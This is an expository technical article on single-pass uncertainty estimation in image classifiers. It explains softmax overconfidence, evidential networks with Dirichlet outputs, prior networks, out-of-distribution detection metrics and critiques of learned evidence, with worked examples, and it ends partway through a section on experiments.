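# Evidential neural networks and feature-space density as single-pass signals of uncertainty

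## What uncertainty means and what one forward pass provides

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Uncertainty estimation aims to add a second number that indicates how far a user can rely on that prediction. A hospital could use it to refer a doubtful scan to a doctor, and a car could use it to decide when to fall back on another sensor. Established methods run several networks on the same input, or one network many times with random changes, and measure how much the predictions differ.

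Evidential neural networks and feature-density methods estimate uncertainty from one run of the network, called a forward pass, so they take less computation than methods that need several. An evidential network outputs the parameters of a distribution over its possible predictions (in classification, a Dirichlet distribution). A density method measures how close the network's internal representation of an input is to its representations of the training examples.

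### From an image to a probability

Take a classifier trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and give it a picture of a 4. The pixels form a vector x. Each layer transforms that vector, and the last hidden layer holds the result, a vector z of features. In the notation of Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, z = ψ(x), where ψ stands for every layer except the final one. The final layer is linear. It has one weight vector wᵢ for each class and computes one score per class, wᵢ · z, known as a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

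pᵢ = exp(wᵢ · z) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · z)

Suppose there are three classes and the logits are 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The largest of these, 93.6%, is the softmax confidence.

If we double every feature, the logits become 8, 2 and 0, and the confidence rises to 99.7%. The formula only compares the classes with one another and doesn't measure how far z lies from the features of the training digits. Two classes tie along a decision boundary, and moving z further from that boundary gives more probability to the class on its side, even when z is already far from anything in the training set.

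*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) turned this observation into a theorem about networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region it computes an affine function Vx + a, a matrix times the input plus a constant. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, an input x multiplied by a growing factor α eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on the logits are V(αx) + a, the gap between the largest logit and each of the others grows linearly with α, and the confidence tends to 100%. The theorem holds for almost every x, provided no region's matrix V has two identical rows, a condition that ordinary training almost always satisfies.

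Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because it involves scaling inputs without limit and pixel values are bounded. But their experiments suggest that the bound gives limited protection. They scaled up random noise until the network reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 1.5 for the MNIST network and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When they forced the scaled noise back into the valid pixel range, nearly all of it (98.7% and 99.9%) still received more than 95% confidence. Confidence was lower on unscaled inputs. The CIFAR-10 network averaged 95% on its own test images, 80% on photographs of house numbers and about 83% on noise. The last two figures are lower than the first, but still far too high for inputs that belong to none of the ten classes.

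The behaviour comes from the architecture, and other architectures avoid it. Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, whose outputs shrink with distance from stored training points, gives nearly equal probability to all classes far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) keeps the ReLU layers and adds an extra class, whose probability comes to outweigh those of the original classes as the input moves away from the training data.

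### Randomness, ignorance and regret

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself, while epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. More data could remove only the epistemic kind. The distinction began in risk analysis and reliability engineering. Pearce and colleagues illustrate it with a digit classifier. A pen stroke halfway between a 1 and a 7 has aleatoric uncertainty, because more training digits would teach the network that such strokes are sometimes a 1 and sometimes a 7, but not which one this is. A picture of a shirt has epistemic uncertainty, because nothing in the training data shows the network how to handle it. A softmax layer can learn to output 50/50 for the stroke because similar strokes occur in the training set, but nothing in the training loss determines its output for the shirt.

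The amount of epistemic uncertainty depends partly on the modeller's assumptions. In *Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification*, Chau, Hüllermeier and Sale (2026) describe a point whose class is clear if the boundary between classes must be a straight line, but uncertain, given the same data, if curved boundaries are also allowed.

Regret puts a size on the harm that ignorance does. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, define it at a single input x as

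regret(x) = expected loss of the model's prediction at x − expected loss of the best possible prediction at x

Suppose an ambiguous stroke is truly a 1 with probability 0.6 and a 7 with probability 0.4, and a wrong label has a loss of 1. The best possible prediction is "1", with an expected loss of 0.4. A network that outputs "7" has an expected loss of 0.6, so its regret is 0.2. A network that outputs "1" has zero regret, even though it will be wrong 40% of the time.

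### Kinds of unfamiliar input

The shirt is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning it comes from a different distribution than the training data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, formally defines one distribution as OOD relative to another if nearly all its probability lies in a region where the other has almost none. For example, pictures of cars are OOD for a classifier of animals.

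Researchers distinguish two kinds of shift. Semantic shift introduces new classes, as when a CIFAR-10 classifier, trained on classes such as airplanes, birds and trucks, is given a picture of an apple. Covariate shift changes an image's appearance but not its label, as when a photograph of a dog is blurry. Whether the blurry dog counts as OOD depends on convention. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found no consensus, since earlier tests either left such images out or treated them as OOD. Zhang and colleagues count them as in-distribution because a good classifier should still recognise the dog. In the broader usage, both shifts produce OOD inputs, so writers have to specify which shift they mean.

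The other common division is by difficulty. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues put other small photographs of objects, such as bottles and apples, in the near-OOD group, and put digits, textures and scenery in the far-OOD group. For ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 varied classes, they found no clean division by meaning and sorted the test sets by how well existing detectors did on them, so "far" there means easy to detect. Papers can also label the same test set differently. Zhang and colleagues class OpenImage-O, a set of photographs from outside the ImageNet classes, as far-OOD, while *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) classes it as near-OOD. The 2024 paper also points to more recent work that treats semantic shift as a continuum.

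### Uncertainty from disagreement

Where the data do not determine the answer, models that fit the data equally well will give different ones, and the standard estimates of epistemic uncertainty are based on this disagreement. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) trains several networks on the same data from different random starting weights, with five as the recommended default, and averages their probabilities. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) gets different predictions from a single network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, and Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time, so repeated passes over the same image give different outputs. In a demonstration with a handwritten 1 slowly rotated through twelve images, the predictions went from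 1 to 5 and then to 7, and the softmax outputs of 100 passes varied widely for the middle images.

Averaging the networks' predictions does not by itself separate ignorance from randomness. Two networks that give a shirt 90/10 and 10/90 over two classes average to 50/50, and so do two networks that both give an ambiguous stroke 50/50. The usual remedy is to compute mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. The mutual information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits for the shirt and zero for the stroke. Paplhám and colleagues point out that for an exact Bayesian model, which weighs every possible setting of the weights by how well it fits, mutual information equals the expected regret under logarithmic loss. Five networks only crudely approximate such a model, and their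 disagreement is zero if they have all learned the same mistake.

An ensemble of five also requires five training runs, five sets of weights in memory and five forward passes per input. Dropout needs one training run but many passes per input. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 for their plots and considered ten enough for a reasonable estimate. The passes can run in parallel, so the waiting time need not grow, but the total computation does. *Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2023), a survey of evidential methods, identifies this overhead and the limited diversity of the predictions as weaknesses that a single model with a single pass could avoid.

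### Three questions, and how to score the answers

A user who receives an uncertainty score may want any of three things from it:

1. Has the model seen inputs like this?
2. Would more data change the answer?
3. Is the answer wrong?

The ambiguous stroke is familiar and more data would not help, but the answer may well be wrong. A blurred 2 may look unlike anything in the training set and still get the right label. One score may therefore not serve all three purposes, so each needs its own test. Here are five made-up inputs to the digit classifier, ordered by one minus the softmax confidence.

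| Input | Uncertainty score | Like the training data? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 3 | 0.01 | Yes | Right |
| Photograph of a shirt | 0.04 | No (semantic shift) | Wrong |
| Clear 8 | 0.10 | Yes | Right |
| Blurred 2 | 0.25 | No (covariate shift) | Right |
| Stroke between 1 and 7 | 0.45 | Yes | Wrong |

Researchers usually test for familiarity with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the score ranks a random OOD input above a random in-distribution one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The table has two OOD inputs and three others, giving six pairs. The score ranks the OOD input higher in three of them (the shirt above the clear 3, and the blurred 2 above both clear digits), so the AUROC is 0.5. If the blurred 2 is counted as in-distribution, following Zhang and colleagues, the shirt is the only OOD input. It outranks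 one of the other four inputs, and the AUROC falls to 0.25. The same calculation for errors gives 0.67, because the two wrong answers outrank the three right ones in four of six pairs.

On real benchmarks, plain softmax confidence does much better than in this table, and better than the theorem about ReLU networks would lead one to expect. Pearce and colleagues put its usual AUROC for OOD detection at 75% to 99%, with purpose-built methods typically adding only 1 to 5 points. They attribute this to deep layers filtering for the features that distinguish the training classes. An unrelated image contains few of these features, so its feature vector tends to be short or oddly composed, and a short vector gives low confidence. Halving the features in the three-class example above lowers confidence from 93.6% to 74%. Across five image datasets, they estimated that 4.2 points of lost AUROC came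 from the softmax layer (confident extrapolation, together with confusion between ignorance and class overlap) and 7.4 points from OOD images that land on the same features as training images. No score computed from the features can recover the second loss. They acknowledge that their tests pair each dataset with unrelated ones and involve little aleatoric uncertainty, conditions that favor softmax confidence.

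Calibration measures how well a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy, regardless of how it ranks the inputs. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. The expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence, then averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups, weighted by group size. In the table, the three most confident predictions average 95% confidence and two are right, a gap of 28 points. The other two average 65% and one is right, a gap of 15. The weighted average is 23 points of overconfidence. A classifier can be perfectly calibrated and still have an AUROC no better than chance. This happens if it is right 60% of the time and gives every answer 60% confidence, because identical scores cannot rank the inputs.

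Selective prediction is the most direct test of whether a score can be used to find wrong answers. The model abstains on its most uncertain inputs and answers the rest. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, risk is the average loss on that share, and the risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage. Accepting the inputs in the table one at a time, from the top, gives error rates of 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5. Their mean, a rough version of the area under the curve, is 0.30. A perfect ordering, with both errors last, would give 0.13, and a random ordering would give 0.40 on average. Most of the 0.30 comes from the shirt, an error that is accepted second.

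The best uncertainty score depends on the task. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared many methods on ImageNet as part of *probly*, a software package with a benchmark. An ordinary single network was highly competitive at selective prediction, but deep ensembles clearly beat it at detecting far-OOD images.

Whether more data would change the answer is the hardest of the three to check. One can collect the data and retrain, or measure the regret, but regret depends on the true label probabilities at each input, and a standard dataset records only one label per image. Paplhám and colleagues observe that researchers therefore use substitutes: OOD detection, selective prediction, and active learning, in which people use the score to choose which inputs to label next. Hofman and colleagues describe OOD detection as the most common proxy for the quality of an epistemic estimate.

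## Evidence as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution

A softmax output of 50/50 can mean either that the outcome is random or that the network had no evidence. The Dirichlet distribution from an evidential classifier can distinguish these cases because its average and spread can vary separately. It is a second-order distribution, meaning a distribution over lists of class probabilities.

### The Dirichlet distribution

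With K classes, the possible lists of probabilities p = (p₁, …, p_K) form a simplex. For three classes this is a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one class, and the centre stands for equal probabilities. A Dirichlet distribution spreads a density over the simplex, using one positive parameter αₖ for each class:

D(p | α) = (1 / B(α)) · p₁^(α₁ − 1) · … · p_K^(α_K − 1)

B(α) = Γ(α₁) · … · Γ(α_K) / Γ(S), where S = α₁ + … + α_K

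The constant B(α) makes the density integrate to one. Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial and satisfies Γ(a + 1) = a · Γ(a). The sum S is the total concentration, which some papers call the precision or the Dirichlet strength.

The mean follows in one step. Multiplying the density by pₖ raises the exponent of pₖ by one, so integrating the product gives the same constant B with αₖ + 1 in place of αₖ, divided by the original B(α):

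E[pₖ] = [Γ(αₖ + 1) / Γ(αₖ)] · [Γ(S) / Γ(S + 1)] = αₖ / S

The variance of pₖ is E[pₖ] · (1 − E[pₖ]) / (S + 1). Doubling every parameter therefore leaves the mean unchanged and roughly halves the variance.

In Bayesian statistics, the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution act like counts. Ulmer and colleagues show that after Nₖ observations of class k, a Dirichlet with parameters αₖ becomes one with parameters αₖ + Nₖ. Suppose someone draws balls, with replacement, from an urn with an unknown mix of three colours. They start with parameters (1, 1, 1), which treat every mix as equally likely, and after they draw eight red balls and one green, the parameters become (9, 2, 1). Similarly, for each input, an evidential network outputs a non-negative number eₖ per class, called evidence, and sets αₖ = eₖ + 1. But the network learns to output this evidence by minimising a training loss, not by counting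 observations.

### Reading scores off the output

The simplest score is vacuity, K/S, which equals 1 when there is no evidence and falls towards 0 as evidence accumulates. Here are three possible outputs for a three-class problem, with vacuity beside the two entropy-based scores from the previous section.

| Evidence | Parameters | Mean | Vacuity | Mutual information (bits) | Entropy of the mean (bits) |
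|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 1 | 0.38 | 1.58 |
| (40, 40, 40) | (41, 41, 41) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.58 |
| (8, 1, 0) | (9, 2, 1) | (0.75, 0.17, 0.08) | 0.25 | 0.11 | 1.04 |

The first two outputs have the same mean, so a softmax layer would give the same probabilities for both, but the Dirichlet distinguishes them. The standard deviation of each class probability is 0.24 with no evidence and 0.04 with 40 units per class. The first output would suit a picture of a shirt, and the second would suit a kind of scrawl that has turned out to be each of three digits equally often.

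Mutual information is still the entropy of the mean minus the average entropy, but the average now runs over the Dirichlet instead of over several networks. It has an exact formula, so it needs no sampling:

average entropy = Σₖ (αₖ / S) · [ψ(S + 1) − ψ(αₖ + 1)]

where ψ, the digamma function, is the derivative of ln Γ.

Of the last two rows, (40, 40, 40) has the higher entropy of the mean, but (8, 1, 0) has the higher vacuity and mutual information. Which ranking is better depends on the purpose. If the means are correct, the best guess is wrong two times in three for the second row and only one time in four for the third, so entropy is the better guide to errors. Someone choosing which inputs to label next would prefer vacuity or mutual information, because the 120 units of evidence behind the second row leave little to learn.

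Vacuity and mutual information usually rank inputs in the same order, but they can disagree when two inputs have similar values. Evidence of (20, 0, 0) has a vacuity of 0.130 and a mutual information of 0.053 bits, while evidence of (7, 7, 7) has a lower vacuity, 0.125, but a higher mutual information, 0.058 bits. This happens because vacuity depends only on the total evidence, while mutual information also depends on how the evidence is divided among the classes.

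### Training without unfamiliar examples

The name "evidential deep learning" comes from Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*. They replaced the softmax in an ordinary image classifier with a ReLU, so that no output was negative. They read these outputs as evidence and added one to each to get the Dirichlet parameters.

Their interpretation comes from subjective logic, a formal system for reasoning with degrees of belief. An opinion in this system gives each class a belief mass bₖ and leaves a remainder u for "it could be any of them":

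bₖ = eₖ / S,  u = K / S,  b₁ + … + b_K + u = 1

The remainder u is the vacuity. For evidence (8, 1, 0), the beliefs are 0.67, 0.08 and 0, and u is 0.25. Adding an equal share of u to each class's belief gives the Dirichlet mean, which for the first class is 0.67 + 0.08 = 0.75.

Training data contain class labels and no target values for evidence, so the loss has to work from labels alone. Let yⱼ be 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. For one list of probabilities p the squared error is Σⱼ (yⱼ − pⱼ)². Sensoy and colleagues averaged it over all the lists in the predicted Dirichlet, which gives

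L = Σⱼ [(yⱼ − p̂ⱼ)² + p̂ⱼ(1 − p̂ⱼ) / (S + 1)], with p̂ⱼ = αⱼ / S

The first term measures how far the mean is from the label, and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet. For the earlier output (8, 1, 0), the loss is 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13 if the first class is correct and 1.29 if the second is. An output with no evidence has a loss of 0.83 in either case, so evidence for the right class lowers the loss, and strong evidence for a wrong class raises it. Sensoy and colleagues also tried two losses based on logarithms, but found that they produced excessive belief and less stable results.

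This loss can still be low when the network assigns a good deal of evidence to wrong classes, provided the true class has more. For example, a network might learn that a large loop is evidence for a 0, and there may be too few 6s with the same loop to correct it. Sensoy and colleagues therefore added a penalty for evidence assigned to wrong classes. They reset the true class's predicted parameter to 1, so that evidence for that class isn't penalized, and then compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the result from the flat Dirichlet (1, …, 1). The KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical. For the output (9, 2, 1), the penalty is 0.27 if the first class is correct, since the reset parameters are (1, 2, 1), and 2.12 if the second class is correct, since they are then (9, 1, 1).

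The penalty has a weight of min(1, t/10), where t is the current training epoch, so it increases gradually. If the penalty had full weight from the start, it could push the evidence for difficult images to zero before the network had learned to classify them.

Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, argue that the penalty makes ignorance and randomness hard to tell apart. Where two classes overlap, similar inputs carry different labels, and the network is penalized for the evidence it gives to one class each time the label is the other. Suppose a stroke is a 1 half the time and a 7 half the time, in a three-class problem with the penalty at full weight. The average loss is lowest when each of the two digits gets only about 0.25 units of evidence, which gives a vacuity of about 0.86 however many such strokes the training set contains.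 In their experiments, total concentration was closely tied to the true class. In text classifiers, the class could sometimes be predicted from it as accurately as by the model itself. The link was weak or absent in two methods that train on OOD samples.

The tests that made the method known date from 2018 and used small networks. Sensoy and colleagues trained one evidential network on MNIST digits and showed it letters, then trained another on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and showed it the other five. On familiar images, the evidential network was 99.3% accurate on MNIST, against 99.4% for a softmax network, and 83% accurate on the five CIFAR-10 classes, against 76%. On unfamiliar images, its predictions were closer to equal probabilities than those of dropout, a deep ensemble and several Bayesian networks. To treat all methods alike, Sensoy and colleagues scored this comparison by the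 entropy of the mean prediction, so it reveals little about vacuity. They also plotted entropy only for the unfamiliar images. A network that assigns high entropy to every image can do well on such a plot, so AUROC would have been a stricter test.

Ulmer and colleagues trained an evidential network on the Iris data, which record petal measurements for three species, and compared it with an ensemble of 50 networks and with 50 dropout passes. For a flower roughly equidistant from all three species, the evidential network's Dirichlet was almost flat, while the other methods' predictions favoured two of the species. But for a flower in another gap in the data, between two species, the evidential network's Dirichlet was concentrated on one of them.

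### Training with a chosen set of unfamiliar examples

The loss in *Evidential Deep Learning* covers only training data, so it doesn't constrain the network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) includes unfamiliar inputs in training. Its prior network sets αₖ to the exponential of the k-th logit, so the Dirichlet's mean αₖ/S is exactly the softmax probability. Any softmax classifier can therefore be read as predicting the mean of a Dirichlet. But adding the same constant to every logit rescales S without changing the probabilities, so ordinary training doesn't determine S.

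Prior networks are trained to match a target Dirichlet for each image. For an in-distribution image, the target is a sharp Dirichlet near the corner of the correct class, for example (101, 1, 1). For an image from a separate OOD training set, it is the flat Dirichlet (1, 1, 1). The loss is the KL divergence between target and output, summed over both sets. In the 2018 tests, this raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC for detecting OOD images from 90.8% to 98.5% on house numbers, and from 88.7% to 94.6% on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The baseline score was the entropy of an ordinary softmax network. The prior network's score was differential entropy, which measures the spread of the Dirichlet density and is highest when it is flat.

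Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, traced a flaw in how this loss handles ambiguous inputs to the direction of the KL divergence, which is not symmetric. For the half-1, half-7 stroke, half of the training copies have the target (101, 1, 1) and half have (1, 101, 1). The 2018 version, called forward KL, in effect fits one Dirichlet to the mixture of the two, which has a peak in each of two corners. A single Dirichlet can cover both peaks only by spreading out. The best fit has parameters of about (0.28, 0.28, 0.17). Their total concentration of 0.7 is lower than the 3 of the flat Dirichlet meant for OOD inputs.

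Reversing the divergence changes the effective target to a single Dirichlet whose parameters, (51, 51, 1), are the average of the two. Its total concentration is 103, the same as for a clear digit, and its mean is close to 50/50 between the first two classes. This is the intended output for a familiar input whose label is random.

The forward-KL fit also makes mutual information and differential entropy rank the inputs in opposite orders. Its mutual information is 0.89 bits, against 0.38 for the flat Dirichlet, so the ambiguous stroke scores as more uncertain than an OOD image. But its differential entropy is about −4.3, against −0.7 for the flat Dirichlet, which makes the stroke score as less uncertain. The differential entropy is lower because parameters below 1 concentrate the density at the edges of the triangle. This disagreement probably explains a 2018 result from Malinin and Gales,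 who added heavy noise to MNIST digits in training and testing, and measured how well the network distinguished them from characters in other alphabets. AUROC was 99.8% with differential entropy but 22.3% with mutual information, far worse than chance.

Reverse KL also improved accuracy. On CIFAR-10, test error fell from 14.7% with forward KL to 7.5% with reverse KL, close to the 8.0% of a standard network and the 6.6% of a five-network ensemble. The OOD results depended heavily on the two datasets involved. Malinin and Gales used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, as the OOD training set for the CIFAR-10 network, and TinyImageNet for a CIFAR-100 network.

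| Training data | OOD training set | OOD test set | Prior network AUROC | Ensemble AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 98.2% | 89.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 95.7% | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | House numbers | 84.8% | 78.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | LSUN (scenes) | 100.0% | 85.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 57.8% | 76.5% |

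The same CIFAR-100 network separated scenes perfectly but did little better than chance on CIFAR-10, where the ensemble beat it by almost 19 points. Malinin and Gales attribute the poor CIFAR-10 result to the classifier's limited accuracy and to an OOD training set that offered too little contrast.

The results therefore depend heavily on the choice of OOD set, which determines where the network learns to place the edge of the familiar region. The loss gives no target for an image that resembles neither the training set nor the OOD set, and if the two sets overlap, similar images get opposite targets. A flat output is also weaker evidence of ignorance than it looks, since it may only mean that an image resembles the examples people labelled as unfamiliar. Developers can borrow another dataset or generate artificial points at the edge of the training data, but either way they are guessing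 which unfamiliar inputs the network will meet, because the true distribution is unknown. The wins over the ensemble should also be discounted somewhat, because its member networks were standard classifiers trained without OOD images.

### The zero-evidence region

Zero evidence is a sensible output for an unfamiliar image at test time, but it causes a problem during training, when every image is unfamiliar at first. Pandey and Yu (2023), in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, proved that a training example with zero evidence for every class contributes nothing to learning, even though its label is available and its loss is high.

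The proof uses the chain rule. Let oₖ be the raw output for class k, before the function that turns it into evidence. Training adjusts the network in proportion to

∂L/∂oₖ = (∂L/∂eₖ) · (∂eₖ/∂oₖ)

With a ReLU, the last factor is zero whenever oₖ is negative. If the raw outputs are (−1, −2, −0.5), the evidence is (0, 0, 0) and all three gradients vanish, whatever the label. Softplus, log(1 + exp(oₖ)), and the exponential, exp(oₖ), reduce the problem but don't remove it, because the factor stays positive but shrinks to zero along with the evidence. The exponential's gradient is 1 + exp(oₖ) times that of softplus. The KL penalty can't move an example out of the zero-evidence region, because it only lowers evidence for wrong classes, and it can push more examples into that region.

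Pandey and Yu showed the effect with four MNIST images. A softmax network fitted all four within a few iterations. An evidential network with a ReLU fitted two, assigned zero evidence to the others and stayed at 50% accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the drop in accuracy depended on both the output function and the loss function. The table gives test accuracy for the expected squared error that Sensoy and colleagues preferred and for one of the logarithmic losses they rejected, log S − log α of the true class.

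| Output function | Squared-error loss | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 31.5% | 61.3% |
| Softplus | 15.7% | 74.5% |
| Exponential | 43.0% | 76.1% |
| Exponential with Pandey and Yu's added term | 75.7% | 76.4% |

The preference for squared error comes from small problems and does not hold with 100 classes. Pandey and Yu point out that this loss never exceeds 2, which limits how strongly training can correct the network for a mistake.

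Their added term is −ν · log(e), where e is the evidence for the true class and ν is the vacuity, held fixed while the gradient is computed. With an exponential output, log(e) is the raw output for the true class, so the gradient of the term is −ν. This gradient is strongest, at −1, for an example with no evidence and weakens as evidence grows. In a run with the logarithmic loss and a full-strength KL penalty, all 50,000 training images ended with average evidence of 0.01 or less under ReLU, compared with 48,318 under the exponential and only 30 with the added term.

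The benefit for detecting unfamiliar inputs was much smaller. For a CIFAR-100 network with house numbers as the OOD set, vacuity reached an AUROC of 0.743 with a ReLU, 0.880 with the exponential and 0.883 with the added term. Ordinary softmax confidence scored 0.867, so the best evidential result was only 1.6 points above a plain classifier on this pair of datasets.

*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (Pandey, Choi and Yu, preprint, December 2025) extends the remedy with a term that acts directly on the raw output and switches off once that output is positive, so it also works with functions that have no inverse, such as ReLU. The paper also proposes an output function that is exponential below zero and linear above it, which keeps the gradient for low evidence and stops high evidence from exploding. Averaged over three runs, the new term raised accuracy on CIFAR-100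 from 75.6% to 76.1% with softplus and from 75.8% to 76.0% with the exponential. On Tiny-ImageNet the gains were 0.4 to 0.6 points. Some of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs. Choosing a different output function recovers most of the accuracy lost with ReLU.

The term makes a bigger difference when the KL penalty is strong. With the penalty at full weight on CIFAR-100, accuracy was about 70% with the term and 34.3% without it. The term is useful because weakening the penalty instead causes other problems. With no penalty, the networks assigned low vacuity to nearly every test image, so vacuity no longer helped identify mistakes.

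Pandey and colleagues also tried the method in a network that restores damaged photographs of faces by choosing entries from a learned codebook of image parts. Where vacuity was high, they blended the ten entries with the most belief instead of using only the top one. Blending raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of fidelity, from 21.79 to 22.33. The original softmax version scored 21.90. Their main comparison doesn't include a softmax version with the same blending, so the gain may come more from the blending than from vacuity.

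Calibration remains a weakness. At full penalty weight, the collapsed network had an expected calibration error of 1.6%, because it gave nearly equal probabilities to every class and was seldom right. The regularised network was twice as accurate but had a calibration error of 26.4%, because it was right far more often than its probabilities implied. Both kinds of network became more underconfident as the penalty grew, and Pandey and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

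## Whether learned evidence measures what the network does not know

Although evidence plays the part of a count in the Dirichlet, a network learns it by minimising a loss. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, argue that it therefore fails as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

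1. Epistemic uncertainty about familiar inputs shrinks as the training set grows, and vanishes with infinite data.
2. The common evidential losses pull the network's Dirichlet towards a target that doesn't depend on the size of the training set.
3. So the spread of the learned Dirichlet is not epistemic uncertainty.

### The fixed target

Take a single input x with true class probabilities η = (η₁, …, η_K), and let Q be the Dirichlet that the network outputs for it. A common evidential loss adds two terms. One is the logarithmic loss, averaged over the lists of probabilities p in Q. The other is the KL divergence from Q to a prior Dirichlet with parameters α₀ (usually all ones), multiplied by a weight λ. Averaged over the labels that x can carry, the loss is

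L(Q) = E_Q[−Σₖ ηₖ log pₖ] + λ · KL(Q ‖ D(α₀))

The KL divergence is itself an average over Q, of log Q(p) − log D(p | α₀), so the two terms combine:

L(Q) = λ · E_Q[log Q(p) − log(D(p | α₀) · p₁^(η₁/λ) · … · p_K^(η_K/λ))]

A Dirichlet density is a product of powers of the pₖ. Multiplying it by pₖ^(ηₖ/λ) adds ηₖ/λ to each parameter, which gives another Dirichlet, up to a constant factor. With ν = 1/λ,

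L(Q) = λ · KL(Q ‖ D(α₀ + νη)) + constant

The loss is therefore lowest when the network outputs α₀ + νη. Shen and colleagues prove a version of this result for any prior and any likelihood.

The target does not depend on the number of training examples. Suppose two classes have true probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. With λ = 0.01 the target is (91, 11), whether the network trains on a hundred examples or a million. With λ = 0.1 it is (10, 2), and the mean for the first class drops to 0.83 because the prior has more weight. The table compares these targets with the Dirichlet that results from starting from a flat prior and counting observations, if exactly 90% of them belong to the first class.

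| Observations | Counting | Learned, λ = 0.1 | Learned, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (10, 2) | (10, 2) | (91, 11) |
| 100 | (91, 11) | (10, 2) | (91, 11) |
| 1,000,000 | (900,001, 100,001) | (10, 2) | (91, 11) |

The learned Dirichlet matches the one obtained by counting observations only when λ is one divided by the number of observations. Bayesian updating adds up the losses from all observations and applies the prior once, while evidential training applies the penalty to every example. A fixed λ therefore amounts to assuming that every input has been seen 1/λ times. For a coin, lowering λ as the tosses accumulate could correct this. For images, no single value works, because some kinds of image are common in the training set and others are rare. With a flat prior, the target's total concentration is K + 1/λ for common and rare kinds alike, so they have the same vacuity.

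The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty also depends on λ. It is usually the average entropy over the Dirichlet, which is 0.49 bits for (91, 11) and 0.59 bits for (10, 2). The true value for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.47 bits, and a training setting should not affect it.

### How far the theorem reaches

Shen and colleagues show that several methods with different motivations share this loss. These methods include belief matching, which derives the loss from variational inference, two networks that compute evidence from feature density, and the reverse-KL prior network on in-distribution images. The theorem does not cover the forward-KL prior network or Fisher-EDL, a variant that weights the squared error by how much information each Dirichlet parameter carries, but Shen and colleagues expect that Fisher-EDL also fits an arbitrary target.

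The formula α₀ + νη doesn't describe the result of Sensoy and colleagues' original method. Shen and colleagues include that method, but they write its penalty as the KL divergence of the whole Dirichlet from the prior, whereas the original penalty excludes evidence for the true class. For a clear digit that always carries the same label, the loss keeps falling as evidence for that label grows, so the evidence has no finite target. For a stroke labeled 1 half the time and 7 the other half, the best output is the one from the previous section, about 0.25 units of evidence for each label.

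Neither result depends on how many such images the training set contains, and the reason is general. If a loss compares an output Q with one label at a time, its expected value at x is

Σₖ ηₖ · loss(Q, k)

This sum includes the true probabilities and the loss's settings, but not the number of examples. So if λ doesn't change with the size of the training set, the second premise holds for Sensoy and colleagues' method, even though the exact formula fails.

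The theorem describes an ideal network, flexible enough to output anything, trained on infinite data to the global minimum. In a real training set, most images appear once, with one label each, and the network has to interpolate between them. More data could affect its evidence for inputs between those images in ways the theorem doesn't rule out, so the claim also needs experiments.

The theorem, like the loss, applies only to inputs that occur in training. If a network trained without OOD examples assigns little evidence to an unfamiliar image, that is due to its architecture and the path of optimisation.

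### Experiments on sample size and unfamiliar images

To test the first implication, Shen and colleagues trained four kinds of evidential network on training sets of different sizes and measured the average mutual information on held-out images. Accuracy rose with more data, but mutual information stayed almost constant and never approached zero. When they varied λ, the estimated aleatoric uncertainty also changed. They saw both patterns again on artificial two-dimensional data.

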